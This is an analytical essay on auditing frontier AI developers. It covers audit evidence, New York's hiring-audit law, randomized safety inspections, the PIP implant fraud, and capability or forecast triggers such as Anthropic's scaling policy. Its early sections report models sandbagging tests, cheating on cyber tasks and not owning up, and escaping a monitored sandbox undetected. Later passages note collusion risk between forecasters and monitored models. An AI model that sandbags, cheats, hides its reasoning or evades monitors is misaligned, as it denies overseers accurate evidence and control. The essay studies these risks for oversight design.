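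Tests of ability can mislead too. Anthropic has warned that a model might deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous skills, either on a person's instructions or by its own choice, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. Models can also raise their scores by cheating. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reported that five models given cybersecurity tasks by UK AISI broke the rules in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs. Asking the models afterwards whether they had cheated did not reliably reveal it.

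Auditors can reduce these problems by building tests from real work inside the company, examining the model's internal states, or training a copy of the model further to bring out hidden abilities. They can also compare test results with logs of real use, but a log that shows no incidents is weak evidence if the monitor misses some. In one UK AISI experiment, models tried to leave a simulated closed environment while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of runs. When it tried under the weakest protections, it escaped without triggering an alarm 45% of the time, compared with less than 15% for earlier models, according to *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技.

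Reading a model's written reasoning helps auditors less than it used to, because models can now do more without writing it down. When tested on mathematics problems without any written working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved ones that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, while earlier models had managed only six-minute ones. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than expected. Auditors may therefore need to replace a method next year even if it works now.

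### Judging the evidence

After gathering the evidence, the auditor has to decide whether each claim is true and whether the company has shown it to be true. METR treated these as separate questions when it reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by doing research and development on its own.

Anthropic's main evidence was a survey of 16 employees on whether the model could, with modest improvements, replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The lowest available answer was a chance of less than 50%, so the results couldn't distinguish an employee who thought it impossible from one who put the chance at 45%. Five employees first gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never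 directly answered the question.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) grades each main claim on whether Anthropic presented its evidence clearly, whether the reasoning supported the claim, and whether METR agreed. METR agreed that the risk was very low but found the evidence in the report inadequate. METR based its own conclusion on its tests of the model and on months of public use without a credible report of the model automating a dangerous field.

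A simple pass would have left out the more useful half of this verdict. The next model may be more capable, and a survey that can't distinguish 0% from 49% could then miss a danger. METR recommended a larger survey with neutral wording and an option such as "less than 1%". It also objected that AI could greatly speed up research, and so create much of the same risk, long before it could do all the work alone.

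METR's review took about seven weeks. By the time it was finished, Anthropic had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which the review did not cover. If auditors start only after the company has finished its own report, their findings may always be one model behind. They could start earlier by reading drafts, provided they don't help write them.

### Reporting and following up

A usable audit report contains the scope, the assurance level, the conclusions and the reasoning behind them. Brundage and colleagues want the company's board, and in some cases a regulator, to receive the full text. The public would get a summary that the auditor confirms is fair. "We found no evidence of danger" should always come with a description of the search, because an auditor could write that after three weeks of black-box testing or after a year inside the company.

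The company should see a draft so that it can correct mistakes, but it may also ask for other changes. After feedback from OpenAI, Wijk and colleagues changed the structure, emphasis and tone of their report as well as its factual claims. Readers can't judge whether all these changes were improvements. If auditors attached the company's comments and their own replies to the report, readers could see which changes the company had asked for.

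Confidentiality terms differ more between audits than is apparent from the published reports. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the incident report, but the researchers could state whether anything important was missing. In the monitoring pilot, OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public received a broad summary. The evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed. Anthropic removed nothing from METR's 2026 review, but had the right to veto its publication.

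A veto over publication is the most damaging of these terms, because the public may see only the reports that companies liked. Anthropic reduced this risk by letting METR say publicly that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if no report appeared. METR wants future checks before publication to be limited to removing sensitive details. An outsider can vouch for those removals, as METR did in 2025 after comparing the full and public versions of Anthropic's earlier report.

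After the report, someone has to check the fixes. OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting the safeguards it was using, but neither had verified this when the summary came out. The contract should pay for a return visit in which the auditor repeats each failed test, because an email from Corvid saying it has fixed a problem doesn't show that the fix works.

A clean report also needs an expiry date. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors reassess slow-changing matters, such as how a company makes decisions, once or twice a year. A new release or a serious incident would trigger an extra review, and software would monitor changes in filters and settings. If Corvid gave its model a web browser in July, the June finding would no longer apply until somebody had tested the model with the browser.

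### What a clean report is worth

A hypothetical example shows how much a clean audit report should reassure people. Suppose 5% of companies have a serious hidden flaw. Auditors find 70% of these flaws, but also raise a false alarm at 10% of the companies without one.

Out of 1,000 companies, 50 have a serious flaw. The auditors catch 35 of them and give the other 15 a clean report. Of the 950 sound companies, 95 get a false alarm and 855 get a clean report. That makes 870 clean reports, 15 of them for companies with the flaw, so a clean report lowers the chance that a company has the flaw from 5% to about 1.7%.

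Now suppose companies hide their flaws, so auditors find only 20% of them, catching 10 of the 50 and clearing the other 40. There are now 895 clean reports, each with about a 4.5% chance of having missed a flaw. A clean report may look the same as before, but the public learns almost nothing from it.

The result also depends on how much people trusted the company to begin with. In odds, the effect of a clean report is

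> odds after = odds before × (share of flaws missed ÷ share of sound companies cleared)

With the original figures, the multiplier is 0.30 ÷ 0.90, so a clean report cuts the odds of the flaw to a third of what they were. If 30% of similar companies have the flaw, the chance that this one has it falls to 12.5% after a clean report. With concealment, the multiplier is 0.80 ÷ 0.90, and the chance falls only to about 28%.

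In the original example, only 35 of the auditors' 130 alarms (27%) concern a real flaw. A regulator should therefore treat a bad report as a reason to investigate quickly, and perhaps to delay a release in the meantime, but not as proof. Adding a second auditor who also catches 70% of flaws, and whose misses are unrelated to the first's, would reduce the chance of a real flaw after two clean reports to about 0.6%. If both auditors rely on logs that the company selected, they will probably miss the same flaws, and the second report will add little.

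Nobody knows the real detection rate for audits of frontier developers, and with so few companies, learning it from experience would take many years. Regulators could estimate it sooner by planting faults. A developer would set up a test copy of its systems with known problems, such as a filter switched off for one customer or a missing safety review, and the auditors would look for them without knowing how many there were. If they found only four out of twenty, their clean reports would be about as weak as evidence as those in the concealment example.

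## What compulsory audits have achieved so far

No study has yet measured whether audits of frontier developers reduce harm. The audits are too new and the developers too few, and the worst outcomes the audits are meant to prevent have not happened. The available evidence comes from a law on simpler AI systems and from other industries, and its quality varies widely. The best studies use a lottery to decide who gets inspected, so that apart from the inspection, the two groups differ only by chance. When researchers instead pick a similar-looking comparison group afterwards, the groups may differ in ways they miss. Scandals can show how a particular system failed, but they don't show how often such systems fail.

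By that measure, the Gujarat experiment is still the best evidence that private audits work better when the company doesn't choose or pay the auditor.

### New York's hiring audits

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has applied to employers that use automated tools to screen people for jobs or promotion. Every year an independent auditor must check the tool for racial and sex bias. The employer has to post a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

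In *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students acting as job seekers searched for these documents at 391 employers about five months after the law took effect. They found 18 audits and 13 notices.

Nobody can know how many of the employers with missing audits, about 95% of the total, were breaking the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other evidence. Suppose two shops rent the same software for scoring CVs. One gives the score 40% of the weight and the interview and references 30% each, so it needs an audit. The other gives the score 30% and the interview 40%, so it doesn't. Applicants can't see the weights, and the law gives the city no power to seek them out. A missing audit may mean that the employer has no such tool, has decided that its tool is exempt, or is breaking the law.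 *Null Compliance* takes its title from this situation, in which researchers can count only the employers that comply.

Employers also have a reason to decide that they are exempt. An audit that shows bias could help someone sue them for discrimination, and a lawsuit can cost far more than the city's fines, which total at most $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation.

The existing audits provide less evidence than they seem to. For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find up to November 2024. They found 116, covering about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. The main figure in each audit is an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most successful group. If a tool advances 50% of men and 40% of women, the ratio for women is 0.8. American regulators treat a ratio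 below 0.8 as a warning sign. Of 386 ratios in the audits from the student study, 96% were above 0.8. This may mean that the tools are fair, or that employers with worse results did not publish them.

Missing data can also hide bias. Suppose a tool advances 200 of 400 men and 172 of 400 women, a ratio of 0.86, comfortably above 0.8. Another 200 applicants didn't state their sex, and the tool advanced 40 of them. If they were all women, the true ratio is about 0.71. That is an extreme assumption, but Gerchick and colleagues found that missing data could often push the real tools' ratios below 0.8 as well.

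The law sets no pass mark, so even a very poor ratio has no direct consequence under it. According to National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*, the city tells employers in its guidance that they don't have to act on the result. Other laws against discrimination still apply, but somebody has to bring a case.

The city hardly enforced the duties that the law does impose. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the first two years and called enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the city department in charge found one problem in the posted audits of 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. It also reports that the department relied mainly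 on complaints, but 75% of the test calls the Comptroller's staff made to the city's hotline never reached the department. National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) adds that the department had an arrangement for technical help from another city office but didn't consistently use it.

The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations. It has since gained a division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists to help build cases, and WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This In New York City* (2026) advises companies to prepare for tougher enforcement generally. Connecticut's new law on hiring tools, which takes effect in October 2027, borrows from New York's but requires notices instead of bias audits.

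All this is good evidence that Local Law 144 produced few audits and little enforcement. Nobody measured discrimination before and after the law, so we can't tell whether the audits reduced it. Some employers stopped using the tools altogether because of the law, according to Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back*. Whether that helped applicants depends on how biased the human recruiters are, and no law requires employers to audit recruiters for bias.

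### Workplace inspections by lottery

The evidence on workplace safety is much better, partly because California's workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA, randomly chose some firms in dangerous industries for inspection from 1996 to 2006. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 of these firms with 409 similar uninspected ones. Injuries fell by 9.4% at the inspected firms relative to the others, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. The true fall in injuries could be anywhere from about 2% to 16%, if the published confidence interval is on a logarithmic scale, as its midpoint suggests.

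The team's analysis of the inspections was a little less rigorous than that of a clinical trial, to which Levine (2012) compared it before Congress in *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*. The agency drew the inspected firms at random, but the researchers didn't have the list it drew from, so they built the comparison group themselves by matching firms on industry, region and size. The US Department of Labor's *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, a review of the study, rates its causal evidence as moderate for this reason. The reviewers still found the two groups similar before the inspections, which makes it likely that the inspections caused at least part of the improvement.

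Levine's estimate that each inspection saved employers and their insurers $98,000 to $197,000 over five years deserves more caution. Only about $33,000 of this is a saving in workers' compensation, the insurance that pays injured staff. The rest is based on executives' answers to an insurer's survey about the indirect costs of an injury.

The same researchers later studied a federal programme with a proper lottery and a much larger sample of 13,251 workplaces. *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, published by Arnold Ventures, which funded the work, reports that workplaces chosen for inspection had 3% fewer serious injuries over about four years. If inspections had no effect, a difference at least that large would occur about 7% of the time. The figure probably understates the effect of an actual visit, because inspectors never reached about a fifth of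 the chosen workplaces and later visited about a quarter of those not chosen. The published version, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), estimates that each inspection reduced serious injuries by 9%, or 2.4 injuries, over five years. The 3% estimate is safer because the researchers had committed to that calculation in advance. Inspections cost about $3,400 each, so they look like good value even at the lower estimate.

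Johnson and colleagues also calculated that the agency could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by sending inspectors where they would prevent the most. This supports tiered regulation, although a regulator that completely stops choosing some inspections at random will no longer be able to tell whether its inspections work.

These inspectors were public officials who could issue fines, and the hazards were often visible on a factory floor. The studies show that outside checks can reduce harm at a modest cost, but a private auditor hired by an AI developer might not have the same effect.

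Levine's team counted compensation claims instead of the injuries in firms' own logs, because inspectors often make firms keep better logs, and injuries then seem to rise. An AI developer may likewise report more incidents after its first audit because it has started to look for them. A government that wants to know whether audits help should use a measure the developer doesn't record itself, such as how many planted faults the developer's staff catch.

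Six developers are too few for a randomized comparison between companies, but a regulator could randomize which controls are audited within them. If each developer had 20 important controls, such as filters, alerts and release reviews, auditors could examine a random half of the 120 in the first year. In the second year, someone who didn't know which controls had been audited could test them all. Comparing the two halves would understate the benefit of audits if staff also tightened the controls that the auditors had skipped.

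### The certifier that never examined an implant

Around 2000, the French breast implant maker PIP began filling some of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. PIP could sell its implants only if an outside certifier approved its quality system, and it had hired TÜV Rheinland, a large German certification company. TÜV visited eight times between 1998 and 2008 and passed PIP every time. *The Liability of Notified Bodies under the EU's New Approach* reports that TÜV announced all eight visits, never physically inspected an implant and never audited PIP's business records. By the time French investigators uncovered the fraud in 2010, hundreds of thousands of women around the world had PIP implants.

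TÜV's auditors read PIP's design files, batch files and manufacturing instructions, but these all described the approved gel, and PIP hid the other gel during their visits. TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) points out that the criminal courts found TÜV to be a victim of the fraud, and that its job was to verify procedures, not to test products. EU law gives this argument some support. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017) held that a certifier had no general duty to make surprise visits, examine devices or check business records. It had to do more only if it saw evidence of a problem, which an auditor is unlikely to see when reading only what the manufacturer prepares.

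French judges thought that TÜV should have checked PIP more thoroughly. In Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence's *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon* (2021), the court reasoned that PIP's stock records would have shown an obvious mismatch over several years, because the company made far more implants than it could have filled with the approved gel it bought. Surprise visits would then have exposed the fraud. PIP also falsified invoices, so an auditor would have been wise to ask the supplier how much gel it had sold. For an AI developer, the cloud provider's bills could serve the same purpose.

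In 2024 France's highest court held that the certifier could be liable for failing to make unannounced inspections, or inspections prompted by the circumstances (Bandon-Tourret and Clarac, *Product Liability and Safety 2025*, 2025). In January 2026 a court in Toulon ordered TÜV to pay 371 women between €6,000 and €47,000 each, EFE reported. It was the first final award of its kind in the French litigation, almost 16 years after the fraud became public. Liability this delayed can compensate victims, but it gives auditors only a weak incentive to be careful now.

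The PIP fraud shows that an auditor who announces every visit can miss how a company normally operates. PIP could follow the rules on the day, much as an AI model may behave well when it detects a test. This is a single case, though, and a determined cheat might have deceived a better auditor too.

### Enron and the auditors' auditor

Enron collapsed in December 2001 after hiding large debts from its investors. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved its accounts while earning large consulting fees from it. At the time, American accounting firms mostly reviewed each other's work. In 2002 Congress replaced that system with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which registers the auditors of listed companies, inspects their files and can fine or ban them. A compulsory levy pays for most of the board's work. Congress also barred auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to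 the companies they audit.

Audit quality seems to have improved, though the evidence is indirect. Some foreign governments refused to let the board's inspectors in, so Lamoreaux (2016) could compare auditors who could be inspected with auditors who could not. Those who could be inspected were more likely to warn that a client might go out of business, and they reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls. DeFond and Lennox (2011) found that more than 600 small auditors left the market after the reform. These tended to be lower-quality auditors, and the auditors who replaced them were tougher on their former clients.

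Neither study used random assignment, and countries that keep inspectors out may differ in other ways from those that let them in. A warning about a client's finances is only a rough sign of a good audit. The board's inspectors still regularly find audits in which the auditor had too little evidence to support the opinion. Still, it would be hard to argue that auditors did better when only their peers checked them.

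Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI, a non-profit "auditor of auditors" that could revoke an auditor's accreditation and whose standards would need government approval. It would have to be more lenient at first, because American accounting could lose 600 small firms and still function, but far fewer than 600 organisations can audit a frontier developer.

### Which conditions AI laws meet

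Four conditions seem to separate the successes from the failures. The law has to make clear who needs an audit, which New York's did not. Auditors need to make some checks without warning. A bad result has to have consequences for the company. And somebody has to review the work of those doing the checking, as the Comptroller did in New York and nobody effectively did at PIP.

No study has tested these conditions separately. The case for surprise checks rests largely on one fraud and a court's reasoning about it. The case for checking auditors' work is stronger, because Gujarat's reform included repeat measurements and the research on accounting also supports it.

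| Condition | New York City's Local Law 144 | California's AB 1405 and SB 813 | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear coverage | No. Employers judge for themselves whether they need an audit | Clear about who must register as an auditor, but no developer needs an audit | Mostly. The Code requires outside testing of the riskiest models, with two exceptions |
| Surprise checks | Not required | Not required | Not required |
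| Penalties | Up to $1,500 per violation per day, but nothing for a biased tool | An auditor can lose its registration or designation; a developer can simply decline an audit | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover for ignoring or misleading the AI Office |
| A check on the checker | None built in; the Comptroller stepped in from outside | The state can investigate misconduct, but has no duty to inspect routinely | The AI Office can ask developers about their outside evaluations |

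Illinois has filled California's largest gap by making audits compulsory. Surprise checks are the most neglected condition, and they would be fairly easy to add. An auditor already working inside a company could pick a date, ask to see that day's alert log within the hour, and watch an engineer retrieve it. The company would have no time to tidy the log, and the auditor wouldn't have to arrive unannounced.

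### What audits cost

Fees are the easiest cost to estimate. At the rough prices Brundage and colleagues give, a moderate audit costs about $1 million. That is 0.2% of revenue for a developer with $500 million in revenue, California's threshold for a large company. The fee excludes the time engineers spend answering the auditor's questions, which may well cost more, especially if they would otherwise be fixing the safeguards. An auditor can reduce that time by reusing records the company already keeps.

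The fee would be a far greater burden for a small company. Even a basic audit at $300,000 would take 6% of the revenue of a start-up with $5 million in sales. Tiered rules mostly solve this problem by exempting such companies. Placing the audit duty on whoever controls the system also helps. New York placed it on employers, although most rent their tools and neither they nor their auditors can usually see how the software works. If the law had covered the vendor, one thorough audit could have served hundreds of employers, but a city has little power over software companies based elsewhere. A state or national government can more easily place the duty on a frontier developer and exempt the small firms that build on its model.

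The California inspections are some evidence against companies' frequent warnings that outside checks will eliminate jobs or drive them out of business. The firms in the study were small, with 34 employees on average. By 2006, 4.4% of the inspected firms had closed, compared with 5.6% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. But the study was too small to rule out every serious harm, as its estimates are consistent with anything from an 8.4% fall in sales to an 8.8% rise.

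Delay matters more in AI than in most industries. If every release had to wait seven weeks, the time METR took to review Anthropic's risk report, a developer could lose its lead, and users would wait longer for improvements, including safety fixes. Auditing the company once or twice a year avoids most of the delay because it doesn't hold up individual releases. A regulator could then require a separate check before release only for models that cross a danger threshold, where some delay is part of the purpose.

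False reassurance is the hardest harm to measure and may be the largest. Gerchick and colleagues recall that when New York's law took effect, news outlets reported that companies would have to prove that their hiring software "isn't sexist or racist", but the law required only that employers publish some ratios. PIP's certificate did more damage, because it gave the company the European safety mark and helped it sell in more than 60 countries. Surgeons and patients had no practical way to test the gel, so they relied on the mark.

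Few customers will read far enough into an audit report to find its scope and assurance level, so the law could also control how companies use the result. If Corvid advertises that it has passed an independent audit, it should have to say in the same advertisement which model the auditor examined, when, and whether the auditor tested the safeguards or only read about them.

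## Choosing the trigger that switches binding rules on

A regulator that wants to reserve its strictest checks for dangerous models has to choose what triggers them. The trigger should give enough warning and be hard for developers to evade.

### Size, capability, incidents and forecasts

A law can tie its stricter rules to the size of a training run, to what a model can do in tests, to incidents, or to a forecast of harm.

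| Trigger | What the regulator measures | How early it warns | How a developer could game it | Who holds the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Training FLOP, or spending | Before training starts, if developers must declare their plans | Train a small model on a larger one's answers; spend the computing after training instead | The developer, and the cloud provider if it rents chips |
| Demonstrated capability | Results of tests on a model | Once the model exists, often shortly before release | Test half-heartedly; train the model to do badly on the tests | The developer, until it releases the model |
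| Incidents | Harm or near misses in real use | After something has gone wrong | Keep poor logs; classify the event as minor | The developer, unless victims notice |
| Forecasts | The probability of a specified harm by a given date | Possibly months before the dangerous model exists | Hide plans from the forecasters; put pressure on them | The developer has the evidence, the forecasters the estimate |

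Developers know how much computing power a training run will use before it starts, but that amount doesn't measure how dangerous the model will be. In comments on the draft of California's expert report, LawAI, a legal research organisation, points out that developers can now build more capable models with the same computing power, for instance by training a small model on a larger one's answers. LawAI concludes that any threshold based on computing power will become obsolete and that the law should make the threshold easy to update. For now, it still prefers such a threshold, combined with other measures, to one based on features of the company.

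Outsiders can't easily check how much computing was used to train a model. *Over eight months of progress in two* examines whether extra computing explained a jump in the ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. It uses a guess of 10^27 FLOP, based on Anthropic's overall supply of computing, because it found no reliable figure. A trigger based on computing therefore needs a rule requiring developers to report how much they use, and someone to compare the reports with chip purchases and cloud bills. Spending is easier to verify because accountants already audit it, but as chips get cheaper, the same budget buys more training each year.

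Capability tests measure the danger more directly, but they are noisy. METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR put Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so METR had few tasks left that could show its upper limit.

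Companies could also make their models underperform to avoid stricter limits. *How to pace the US frontier*, by forecasters at the AI Futures Project, says auditors could probably detect this, partly by having AI auditors search the company's research for signs of it. That requires access to internal records. Judging the trend accurately does too, because much of the evidence never leaves the company. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's February risk report relied substantially on internal tests and monitoring that the public can't see.

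Incidents are the hardest evidence to dispute, and both of OpenAI's training pauses in 2026 followed one. But the first incident could be a catastrophe, such as an engineered pandemic. Near misses, such as an agent leaving its test environment, come earlier, though the company usually decides whether to call them incidents. In the European Union, the duty to report depends on what counts as a "serious incident". LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues for interpreting that definition according to the law's purpose and for stronger incentives to report voluntarily. If every reported near miss led to heavier rules, companies would have good reason not to look for them. A first report should therefore lead to an investigation, and heavier rules should follow only if investigators find a serious weakness or the company tried to hide it.

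A regulator can combine these triggers. It can use a size threshold to decide which developers must test their models and open their records. Test results or forecasts can then switch on the expensive safeguards, and an incident can do so if the tests and forecasts missed the danger.

### Agreeing on the rule without agreeing on the risk

Holden Karnofsky set out the case for capability triggers in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), an essay for the think tank Carnegie Endowment. He calls the dangerous ability a "tripwire". In his main example, a model reaches the tripwire if its advice could give a malicious person a substantial chance, perhaps more than 10%, of making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon. The person he imagines has a college education, about $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise.

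Once a model has this ability, its developer may release it only in ways that would reliably stop a determined user from getting such advice, and must store it so securely that terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it. A developer that can't do both may not release the model, or even keep it. In practice, that developer would probably have to pause development when early signs of the ability appeared.

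Exam questions and harmless laboratory trials are the usual substitutes for a real attack. Karnofsky adds a third, in which a human expert plays a future AI and advises beginners by text message. This would show where advice helps most. Exam questions are much easier than the real task, so a poor score is fairly good evidence of safety, but a high score proves little. He therefore suggests building in a buffer by starting the safeguards when tests suggest that the ability is near.

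People who disagree about the risk can still accept such a rule, as long as they agree that the safeguards would be right if the ability appeared. Someone who expects the ability next year expects the safeguards then too, while someone who thinks it is decades away expects to pay for little more than testing.

That is an advantage in a divided legislature, but it postpones some of the disagreement. The two sides still have to choose the tests and the size of the buffer, and a sceptic who accepted the rule believing it would never apply will be tempted to dispute the measurement when it does. When they make the bargain, the two sides should agree on who will read the result and by what method, while neither knows whom it will favour.

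Karnofsky acknowledges other limits. If-then rules suit sudden catastrophes better than harms that build up through many small incidents, and testers will probably never be able to rule out a dangerous ability completely. Careful developers could also fall behind careless ones. For voluntary commitments, he suggests an escape clause that would release a company if a rival with no such commitment was close to building a more capable model.

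### How Anthropic's thresholds fared

Anthropic published the first policy of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by Williams and Freund. Anthropic's policy is the most useful to study because the company has publicly explained why it changed its approach.

Part of the plan worked. To satisfy its own policy, Anthropic developed better filters against chemical and biological misuse and switched on its stricter safeguards in May 2025. Anthropic (2026) considers this a success and says the cost was reasonable.

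Measuring whether models had crossed the thresholds went less well. Anthropic's models began to pass most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that it was high either. A long laboratory trial that Anthropic supported was also ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such trials end. Research automation was similarly hard to assess. In its log of changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) says it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating an entry-level researcher's work, but that ruling this out was getting harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like.

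The first version of the policy had a sixfold "scaling buffer", a margin for growth between tests, which didn't work as planned either. In a review after one year, Anthropic admitted that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish that margin, because its methods could not give confident predictions. It also lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six, to avoid rushed work.

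Version 3, released on 24 February 2026, dropped the most demanding promise. Earlier versions implied that Anthropic would stop training or releasing models if it couldn't keep the risk acceptable. The new version separates what the company will do whatever its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry, and strong protection against theft by foreign states is now only a recommendation. In return, Anthropic promises to publish safety goals, which it calls nonbinding, and a risk report every three to six months. It kept its existing safeguards.

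The company's main reason was competition. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Another reason matters more for designing a law. Williams and Freund explain that reaching a higher threshold would have meant very costly safeguards or even a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that it had reached one.

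Karnofsky, by then at Anthropic, led the rewrite. He notes in his defence of it, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that the policy had always allowed Anthropic to drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He concedes that people could easily think Anthropic had bound itself to pause, and says the company is responsible for that impression. A critic in the post's discussion on the forum LessWrong replies that Anthropic's employees had never described the policy as depending on other companies, and that this makes the change from an unconditional promise to a conditional one enormous. According to Zvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, some outsiders now consider AI companies' safety commitments worthless.

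Williams and Freund disliked the update at first but came to think that dropping the promise openly was better than the alternatives, which were to keep it and fall behind, or to keep it and use the escape clause when the time came. They worry that other companies will drop their promises too, without adding the reports. They point out that Anthropic still largely assesses its own work.

The critics are right that a footnote is a poor place to tell people that a promise is conditional. But the episode is a stronger argument against voluntary triggers than against triggers in general. A law that bound every developer would ease competitive pressure. Letting someone other than the developer declare the threshold met would remove the incentive to stay silent, though neither measure would make the biology tests clearer.

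### The threshold Anthropic met in November

Version 3 also replaced two thresholds for automated research with one. The new threshold is a doubling in the pace of progress, with AI plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the change. Anthropic can declare the threshold met if it observes or expects this.

Anthropic did so in a securities filing on 10 November 2026, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner (2026) notes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that a day earlier the company had said, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the earlier one concerns a single model, while the filing concerns the company's whole research effort.

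The measurements were very close to the threshold. Anthropic's August risk report put the acceleration at less than twofold, and METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from the unredacted version. METR then spent 11 weeks studying the company's internal data. Its best estimate for October was a twofold speed-up, but the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3, according to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI. With a range that wide, an honest assessor could have declared the threshold met or not met.

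Little changed when Anthropic declared the trigger met. Under its policy, the company now plans to keep records of all critical development work, use AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour, and pursue ambitious security research. It has no duty to pause, and it says in the filing that it is still "evaluating the implications". Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom. The public cannot check the forecasts behind the decision because Anthropic's redactions prevented METR from sharing them.

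Anthropic still deserves some credit. It admitted in the same filing that it had missed an earlier acceleration until after it happened, and a company that waited for firm results would have disclosed this one later. But a regulator that relies on expectations needs to see the forecasts, and the law should specify what happens once the threshold is met.

### Regulating by forecast

The economist Jason Abaluck wants to make expectations the official trigger. Abaluck (2026), in *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, argues that demonstrated capability comes too late. The tests may be a poor guide to danger, and a model may acquire a dangerous ability that nobody is measuring before it shows the one in the rule. His scheme has five steps:

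1. A government agency, or a body it hires, builds several forecasting systems on different frontier models.
2. The forecasting systems get read-only access to the code, training runs and research notes of every frontier developer.
3. Each separately estimates the probability of specified disasters within 1, 3, 6 and 12 months if current plans go ahead.
4. If the probability crosses a set level, frontier development pauses and people carry out an extensive audit.
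5. Work resumes once the forecast risk of resuming has fallen and stayed down for a fixed period.

The forecasting questions must be as precise as a betting contract. One example asks forecasters to assume that OpenAI releases a future model called GPT-7 before June 2028 without enhanced biological safeguards. They must then estimate the probability that an AI-assisted biological incident kills at least a million people by June 2029 and that access to GPT-7 is a substantial cause. To protect trade secrets, the forecasting systems would run in a secure environment with no outside connection and release only their probabilities, plus sealed explanations for the regulator.

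Abaluck used ForecastBench, a public set of forecasting questions, to check how well AI models forecast. ForecastBench uses the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The best models of 2025–26 did better than those of 2024, by a margin that chance would produce only about 1.3% of the time. They now roughly match the median member of the public but remain behind "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of prediction. The human scores come from a single round in July 2024, so Abaluck had to link the two periods through models that took part in both.

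These results concern ordinary questions and public information. Abaluck next wants to test whether inside access helps, starting with frequent events such as release dates, the scores of unreleased models and security failures short of disaster. Until the systems match superforecasters, he would supplement them with human forecasts.

A forecasting system's good record on release dates is only weak evidence that it can forecast pandemics, and small probabilities are very hard to check. Suppose a system gives each of 100 independent events a 1% chance, and three of them happen. The system may be understating the risk threefold, or it may be accurate, since three or more events would happen about 8% of the time even if every forecast were right. If a forecast leads to a pause, the pause may prevent the event, and nobody will learn whether the forecast was accurate.

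Abaluck doesn't know what probability should trigger a pause, though he considers a 10% chance of extinction within a year clearly too high. He suggests the headline figure might be the largest of the separate risks, but that could hide a serious total. Five independent risks of 0.8% each amount to almost 4%, yet none would reach a 1% trigger. Developers or models might also hide code from the forecasting systems, and a forecasting system might collude with the model it monitors. Abaluck proposes severe penalties for companies that conceal information, and forecasting systems from varied sources, whose identities the companies don't know. He admits regulators probably can't prevent all evasion by models.

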